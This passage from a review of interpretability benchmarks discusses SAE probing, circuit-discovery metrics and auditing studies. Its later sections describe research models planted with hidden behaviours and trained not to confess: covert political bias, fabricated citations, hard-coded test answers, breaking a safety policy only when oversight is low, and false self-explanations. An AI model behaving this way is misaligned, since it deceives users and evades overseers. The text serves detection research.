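The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 latents, an SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

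To test whether the SAEs were losing information, they trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only about 0.001 to 0.002 below probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap was 0.048 for the original Gemma Scope SAEs and 0.039 for the fine-tuned ones. So at least part of the problem lies in the reconstruction, and choosing better latents wouldn't fix that part.

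SAEs did help the team find problems in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes. The linear probe also benefited from these changes and might have done worse without them, so the final scores understate how useful the SAEs were. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found the problems another way with more time.

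### The change of priorities

Smith and colleagues write that these results were "not enough to pivot on their own." They also cite work by Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering in AxBench. Together, these findings made Smith and colleagues doubt that SAEs would transform interpretability, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

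The four sets of results are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the harmful-intent report and the probing study, and Conmy worked on both the report and the unlearning paper. Of the three outside results, only AxBench came from a separate group. AxBench is a shared benchmark, so shared testing played a part in the decision, but the team's own evidence came from a task it had designed. The team couldn't have used SAEBench's ranking of designs to decide whether to use an SAE at all. Smith and colleagues mention SAEBench as an example of how a failed application can become a test for future SAEs.

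The team turned to other subjects, including differences between models, deliberately deceptive models, and models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs as a tool, mainly for investigating puzzling behaviour. Smith and colleagues advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity and more on specific flaws. They cited the progress of Matryoshka SAEs on absorption as an encouraging example.

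Marks, who led the work on SHIFT, objected that the harmful-intent task was a poor test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept, might not produce a sparse probe that generalises better than an ordinary probe. In Marks's view, the task instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. Marks thought it would be fairer to let a person inspect the latents and choose which ones the classifier may use.

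In the exchange that Marks reposted, a member of the DeepMind team replied that the probing result was only one reason for the change, along with several failed applications, known flaws such as absorption, and the shortage of convincing successes. The team member would have accepted an SAE probe that came close to the linear one, but thought the large gap showed that the SAE had missed the right concept. The objection is a good reason not to treat the result as a measure of how well SAEs find a model's features. It matters less for someone choosing a tool to detect harmful requests, since the linear probe performed better and needed less compute.

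Google DeepMind continued to invest in SAEs with Gemma Scope 2, but as tools for other researchers. The project took about 110 petabytes of stored data and produced SAEs and related tools with more than a trillion parameters in total. But McDougall and colleagues write that they are "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" than about debugging strange behaviour and analysing large circuits. Their penalty on frequent latents builds on an experiment in the March report. In that report, Smith and colleagues also criticised the usual way of scoring automated interpretability, which gives every latent equal weight. An SAE could score well by having thousands of latents for particular pairs of words, even if a few uninterpretable latents did most of the reconstruction. They recommended also weighting latents by how often they are active. SAEBench picks latents at random,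 so it doesn't weight them this way.

### EAP-IG and MIB's scores

EAP-IG appears often in later circuit research. Most of the work in the 2025 shared task built on it, and in 2026 both Arora and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their new methods with it. Méloux and colleagues, Geng and colleagues, and Wu, Tonin and Cevher all used it to study how reliable circuits are. Not every study uses it, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, used the older ACDC.

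Researchers have used MIB's scores less consistently. *Circuit Fingerprints* reports CPR and CMD, but on a different scale. Arora and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues both used MIB's tasks but proposed other ways to summarise the results. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour, and don't suggest CPR or CMD as metrics.

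Few groups took part in the 2025 competition. Arad and colleagues count four teams across the two tracks, but the team that submitted the ensembles and the team that submitted the non-linear featurizers shared eight of their nine members. The team behind the improved edge selection included Arad and Belinkov, who helped organise the competition. That leaves only two groups without an organiser. At least one more has since followed with MAttr.

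MIB's influence is easier to see in how researchers design methods. Nikankin and colleagues selected edges differently for CPR and CMD, and MAttr's training closely matches what CPR rewards. This influence may have produced methods that score well on MIB without changing which methods researchers use to study a model.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs became popular without a ranking from either suite. They start from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but imitates a computation instead of copying an activation. It receives the input to one of the model's MLPs and uses a few active latents to predict the MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, latents that read from one layer can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers:

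$$\hat{y}_{m} = \sum_{\ell \le m} W^{\ell \to m} z_\ell$$

Here $\hat{y}_m$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $m$, $z_\ell$ holds the values of the latents that read from layer $\ell$, and $W^{\ell \to m}$ holds the directions they write to layer $m$.

To explain the model's answer to a prompt, a researcher

1. replaces the model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions;
2. keeps the attention patterns and scaling factors from the original run, and adds a correction at each layer so that the activations match the original exactly;
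3. calculates how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the answer;
4. removes the latents and connections that contribute little.

For a question about the capital of France, latents for "France" and "capital" might both feed one that promotes "Paris". With the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, the contributions to a latent simply add up, so the researcher can trace an answer back through them. But the graph doesn't show why the model attended to those tokens, and the corrections can hide errors in the transcoder. Barez and colleagues cite an 18-layer model whose most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the prompts when the MLPs were replaced completely, without corrections.

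The use of transcoders appears to have spread. McDougall and colleagues trained them for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, and trained cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. In 2026, the menu on Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-12b* page listed a circuit tracer alongside SAE evaluations. Barez and colleagues treat building circuits from transcoders as one of the two main approaches to circuit discovery. The other uses methods such as EAP, which work on the model's own components.

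Published uses of the cross-layer version are still rare, however. Barez and colleagues list only three: a study of how models judge "greater than", an open-source extension, and an analysis of multilingual representations. They blame the difficulty of training and using these transcoders. For a model with $L$ layers, activations of $d$ dimensions and $e$ times as many latents as dimensions at each layer, a full set has this many parameters:

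$$N = \frac{e d^2}{2}\,(L^2 + 3L)$$

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, so with $e$ = 32, a set for it would need about 64 billion parameters, roughly 25 times as many as the model has. Single-layer transcoders need far fewer parameters.

McDougall and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder using Anthropic's measure of how much each latent influences the answer. Cross-layer transcoders generally needed fewer latents to account for the same share of the influence, though the published plot covers one prompt. MIB would have been hard to use for this comparison because its circuits are made of the model's own components and have to work on many examples, whereas an attribution graph is made of transcoder latents and describes a single prompt.

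### Advocates among the builders

The people who built the two suites had often helped develop the methods that came first in them. Nanda helped develop both Matryoshka SAEs and SAEBench, and then worked on Gemma Scope 2. Hanna, a member of the MIB team, led the 2024 paper that introduced EAP-IG-inputs. MIB credits EAP-IG-activations to a paper that Mueller, one of MIB's lead authors, co-wrote. Geiger, another lead author, led the work on DAS, the strongest baseline in MIB's other track.

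This makes the suites' influence hard to isolate. Google DeepMind could have learned about Matryoshka training from Nanda without SAEBench, and circuit researchers already had a reason to use EAP-IG because it is fast and fairly accurate. SAEBench probably helped the case for Matryoshka SAEs indirectly, since its tests supplied the absorption figures in the Matryoshka paper. The suites' influence would be clearer if researchers had largely ignored a method until one of the suites ranked it first, but that isn't true of Matryoshka SAEs or EAP-IG. The rankings could still be right, since people who develop methods are often the best qualified to test them, and outsiders were able to overtake EAP-IG on CPR through MIB's public leaderboard.

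Barez and colleagues list SAEBench, MIB, AxBench and RAVEL among the field's benchmarks but still conclude that "widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation are lacking." They note that researchers design methods for different purposes and judge each by its own measures. They also propose their own framework, so they have some interest in finding a gap. The future benchmarks they suggest include tasks with known circuits and suites that cover varied behaviours, and MIB already offers both in part.

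## What can these benchmarks not capture?

SAEBench and MIB score what their builders could check automatically, mostly whether a method finds a labelled concept or the components that matter for a known task. Researchers also hope that interpretability will reveal unexpected concepts and help find faults in the largest models. The two suites give little evidence about whether methods can do either, though some newer tests provide such evidence.

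### Concepts without labels

Most of SAEBench's metrics need labelled data. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that such data exist for only a small part of what a language model represents, so these metrics examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. For example, sparse probing with one latent per task has 35 tasks, so it uses at most 35 latents of an SAE that may have 65,000, or about 0.05%. The score would be the same whether the other latents were meaningless or one of them matched an important concept that nobody has thought of. Automated interpretability needs no labels, but it scores a latent for a common word as highly as a latent for something surprising.

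MIB has a similar limit, because a researcher has to write down an algorithm before anyone can test a method on its variables. Mueller and colleagues point out that a model may use concepts unlike those a person would use for the same task. If Llama adds numbers without a carry, a method that discovered how it adds them would get no credit.

Circuit methods also start from a predefined task and usually assume that the model handles every example of it the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that a single circuit can combine the mechanisms of two different tasks and still be about as faithful as circuits found for each task separately. A good faithfulness score therefore can't rule out that a circuit has merged two mechanisms. The researchers propose grouping examples by how similar the model's computation is on them, then finding a circuit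 for each group. They treat these groups as hypotheses to test, not as established mechanisms.

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding unknown concepts. To test this, a benchmark has to hide the answer from whoever is searching, as the hidden-behaviour tests described below do.

### Locating a mechanism without explaining it

MIB's circuit track scores a list of edges. Wang and colleagues also worked out what each group of heads in their IOI circuit does, but the same edges submitted without that explanation would get the same CPR and CMD.

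The causal variable track comes closer to an explanation, since each swap tests a claim about what an activation represents. But it doesn't test how the model computed that information. In the algorithm for multiple-choice questions, the step that finds the position of the right answer is just a lookup table from questions to positions. Mueller and colleagues chose this deliberately, and they regard locating mechanisms and concepts as a central goal of much of the field.

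Karvonen and colleagues warn that SAEBench's metrics may miss what a researcher learns by inspecting latents by hand. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for full stops that helped to reveal a flaw in a dataset. This latent would probably score well on automated interpretability because its description is easy to apply, but the score would not reflect the flaw.

An older benchmark, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), scores the explanation itself. It contains more than 2,000 functions for language models to investigate. Some are mathematical, some edit text, and others imitate either a neuron that responds to a topic or a part of a model that stores facts. One function returns a country's capital, except for countries in South America, where it returns "undefined". The investigating model chooses inputs, sees the outputs, and describes the function in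 words or code.

Code is easy to check by running it on test inputs. A second language model checks a description in words by picking which of three input-output pairs it fits. Given "returns the capital of a country", it should pick the pair Germany and Berlin rather than Germany and Europe or ruby and red.

GPT-4 did best of the four models tested. Its code was right for 33% of the mathematical functions and 23% of the text functions. Its verbal descriptions passed for 82% of the same text functions, partly because a vague description is often enough to pick the right pair out of three. The best investigator failed to describe 48% of all the functions adequately. It tended to get the general behaviour right but miss exceptions, such as one for South America.

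These results are from 2023, and current models would probably do much better. A more basic limitation is that FIND's investigator sees only inputs and outputs, so the benchmark can't test whether a method can extract such a description from a network's activations and connections.

### Different explanations with equal scores

Even a detailed explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the kind of swapping test that MIB uses, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network. Larger networks have more parts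 to choose from, so the problem is unlikely to disappear with size. (Non-linear featurizers are an extreme case, since they can make almost any algorithm fit.)

SAEs have the same problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

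SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on Pythia-160M. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Larger SAEs overlapped less than smaller ones, and TopK SAEs overlapped less than ReLU SAEs.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE might never have found the citation latent. SAEBench scores each SAE separately, so two SAEs with largely different latents could get the same scores.

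Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average, with most reappearing either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The 75% isn't comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the language model and the SAEs were much smaller and the matching rule used only the decoder.

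The unstable latents were also active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing four times as many of them, to make up for their lower activity, still did much less damage to reconstruction and text prediction than removing stable ones.

The unstable latents in different SAEs covered much the same region of activation space but divided it up differently, so they were not just noise. Suppose one SAE has three latents whose directions are at right angles to each other, and another has a latent that points equally towards all three. That latent's cosine similarity with each of the three is only 0.58, so it counts as unmatched, even though it lies entirely within the space the three directions span.

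Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled latents from many SAEs and built new SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often. After some further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones and had competitive SAEBench scores. A researcher can therefore make an SAE more reproducible with little loss in performance, but its SAEBench scores would not reflect the improvement.

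Another approach is to ask whether two models work in the same way, without first deciding how either one works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose this procedure:

1. Make a variant of each model by changing components outside its circuit for the task, which should leave its algorithm intact.
2. Check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model.
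3. Repeat this with new variants.

The result is a score called congruity:

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and $s$ is the number of comparisons in which a model was closer to its own variant. If two models use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time. In ten rounds, which have 20 comparisons, $s = 11$ gives a congruity of 0.9 and $s = 20$ gives 0.

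Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that use counting to detect duplicates, then made 100 models for each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone barely distinguished them. Models with the same algorithm had high congruity. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

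They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI. The average was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. The method still needs a circuit to start from, because the researcher has to know which components are safe to change. It also can't show which of two rival explanations of a single model is right.

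### Small models and short prompts

The two suites use short texts and models with at most 9 billion parameters. Each MIB prompt, for instance, contains a single sentence or question with no worked examples. Mueller and colleagues left out worked examples because learning from them is itself a behaviour and is hard to separate from the task.

Small models make the tests practical to run, but some of SAEBench's rankings differed between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, so the rankings may not hold for much larger models. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that GPT-2 may use different mechanisms from larger models.

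If two models have high congruity, a researcher might be able to study the smaller one and apply the findings to the larger. Sun and Toneva found that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B were equivalent on IOI, as a previous study of their circuits had suggested. The result is promising, but IOI is one simple task and a model with 2.8 billion parameters is still small.

Neither suite tests whether a method can trace an answer back through a long stretch of reasoning. A MIB circuit explains a choice between two answers at one point in the text. A model that reasons at length may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and all of them are input for each new token. A circuit for the final token could therefore be perfectly faithful but explain only how the model copied a conclusion it had already written.

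Tests from 2026 use larger models and longer conversations. They measure whether a tool helps someone investigate a model, rather than scoring circuits or SAE designs.

### Finding a planted behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy or making up citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that describe the model behaving that way. They then trained the models not to confess. The weaker method trained them on evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours and four training combinations give 56 models.

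The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if a language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
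| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of those three, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

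The three best tools all prompt the model and need no access to its activations. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue instead of a chat. It did especially well on models trained on documents, succeeding 86.6% of the time when they had the weaker training against confessing. These models had learned their behaviour from raw text, so part of the tool's lead comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours.

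Tools that read or change activations helped less. The researchers tried SAEs, two kinds of steering, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations), and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predicted words. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

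SAEs did help in one case. A model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the investigator found this in only one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with an SAE, whose active latents included some for AI governance and criticism of government, but in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE's latents pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator didn't use this evidence and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A poor result can therefore be the investigator's fault, and a more capable agent might do better with the same tool. AuditBench also used only one published set of SAEs, so it can't show whether an SAE with higher SAEBench scores would be more useful.

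A tool can also look useful only because nobody questioned the model well. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by deciding in advance how much each model would reveal. They trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about up to four of ten facts in the prompt. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, others learned to explain it falsely, and the rest learned no explanation.

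The investigator saw ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of one tool, and had to predict its other answers. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. When it did not, methods based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs and circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues explain that gradients show which facts affect the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflect which facts are in the prompt. The gain from gradients was small, even though the simple rules and small model made the setting favourable.

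Results from planted behaviours also depend on how researchers plant them. AuditBench found this across its four training combinations, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a planted behaviour is. New auditing tools also continue to appear without a common comparison. For example, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes briefly retraining a limited part of the suspect model on a small, fixed set of examples. This can reveal a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know its trigger, but nobody has yet compared the technique with other auditing methods.

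### Behaviours nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave a clear trace in a model's activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked instead for odd behaviour in answers to prompts mostly from real users. Their system, CHIVE, edits a prompt in various ways to find what causes the behaviour.

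In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameter names apparently caused the mistake, since it occurred only once in 30 attempts after CHIVE renamed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

The researchers used such cases to test interpretability tools. A language model reads the original conversation and predicts, with or without a tool, whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They tried SAEs, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. None of these improved the predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, and this held for predictor models from three companies. The tools didn't help on a reasoning model either.

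The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. This negative result is more convincing because Karvonen led the work on both SAEBench and activation oracles, and so had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail.

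CHIVE does not test circuit methods. It excludes patching and steering because a predictor that could intervene on the model might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. It also explains behaviours in a 397-billion-parameter model using only prompt edits, so the usefulness of interpretability tools at that size remains unknown.

### Optimising for the test

A shared benchmark also gives researchers a reason to raise their scores without improving their methods. MIB's private test set and less familiar question-answering tasks make it harder to score well by memorising examples or designing a method around IOI.

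These precautions do not protect against a score that rewards the wrong thing, as CPR did with MAttr's exaggerated circuits. The question tasks have also become more familiar since the 2025 competition, in which Arad and colleagues invited teams to improve their scores on them. Mueller and colleagues plan to keep adding to MIB, which would help if they add new tasks.

SAEBench is more vulnerable to selective reporting because researchers run it themselves on public datasets. If someone tries many training settings and reports the best score, that score may partly reflect luck, especially on the noisier metrics.

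When Sheshadri and colleagues built the tools for AuditBench, full runs with the investigator were too expensive to repeat for every design choice. They instead used a quick check of whether a tool's output contained information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check still failed to help the investigator.
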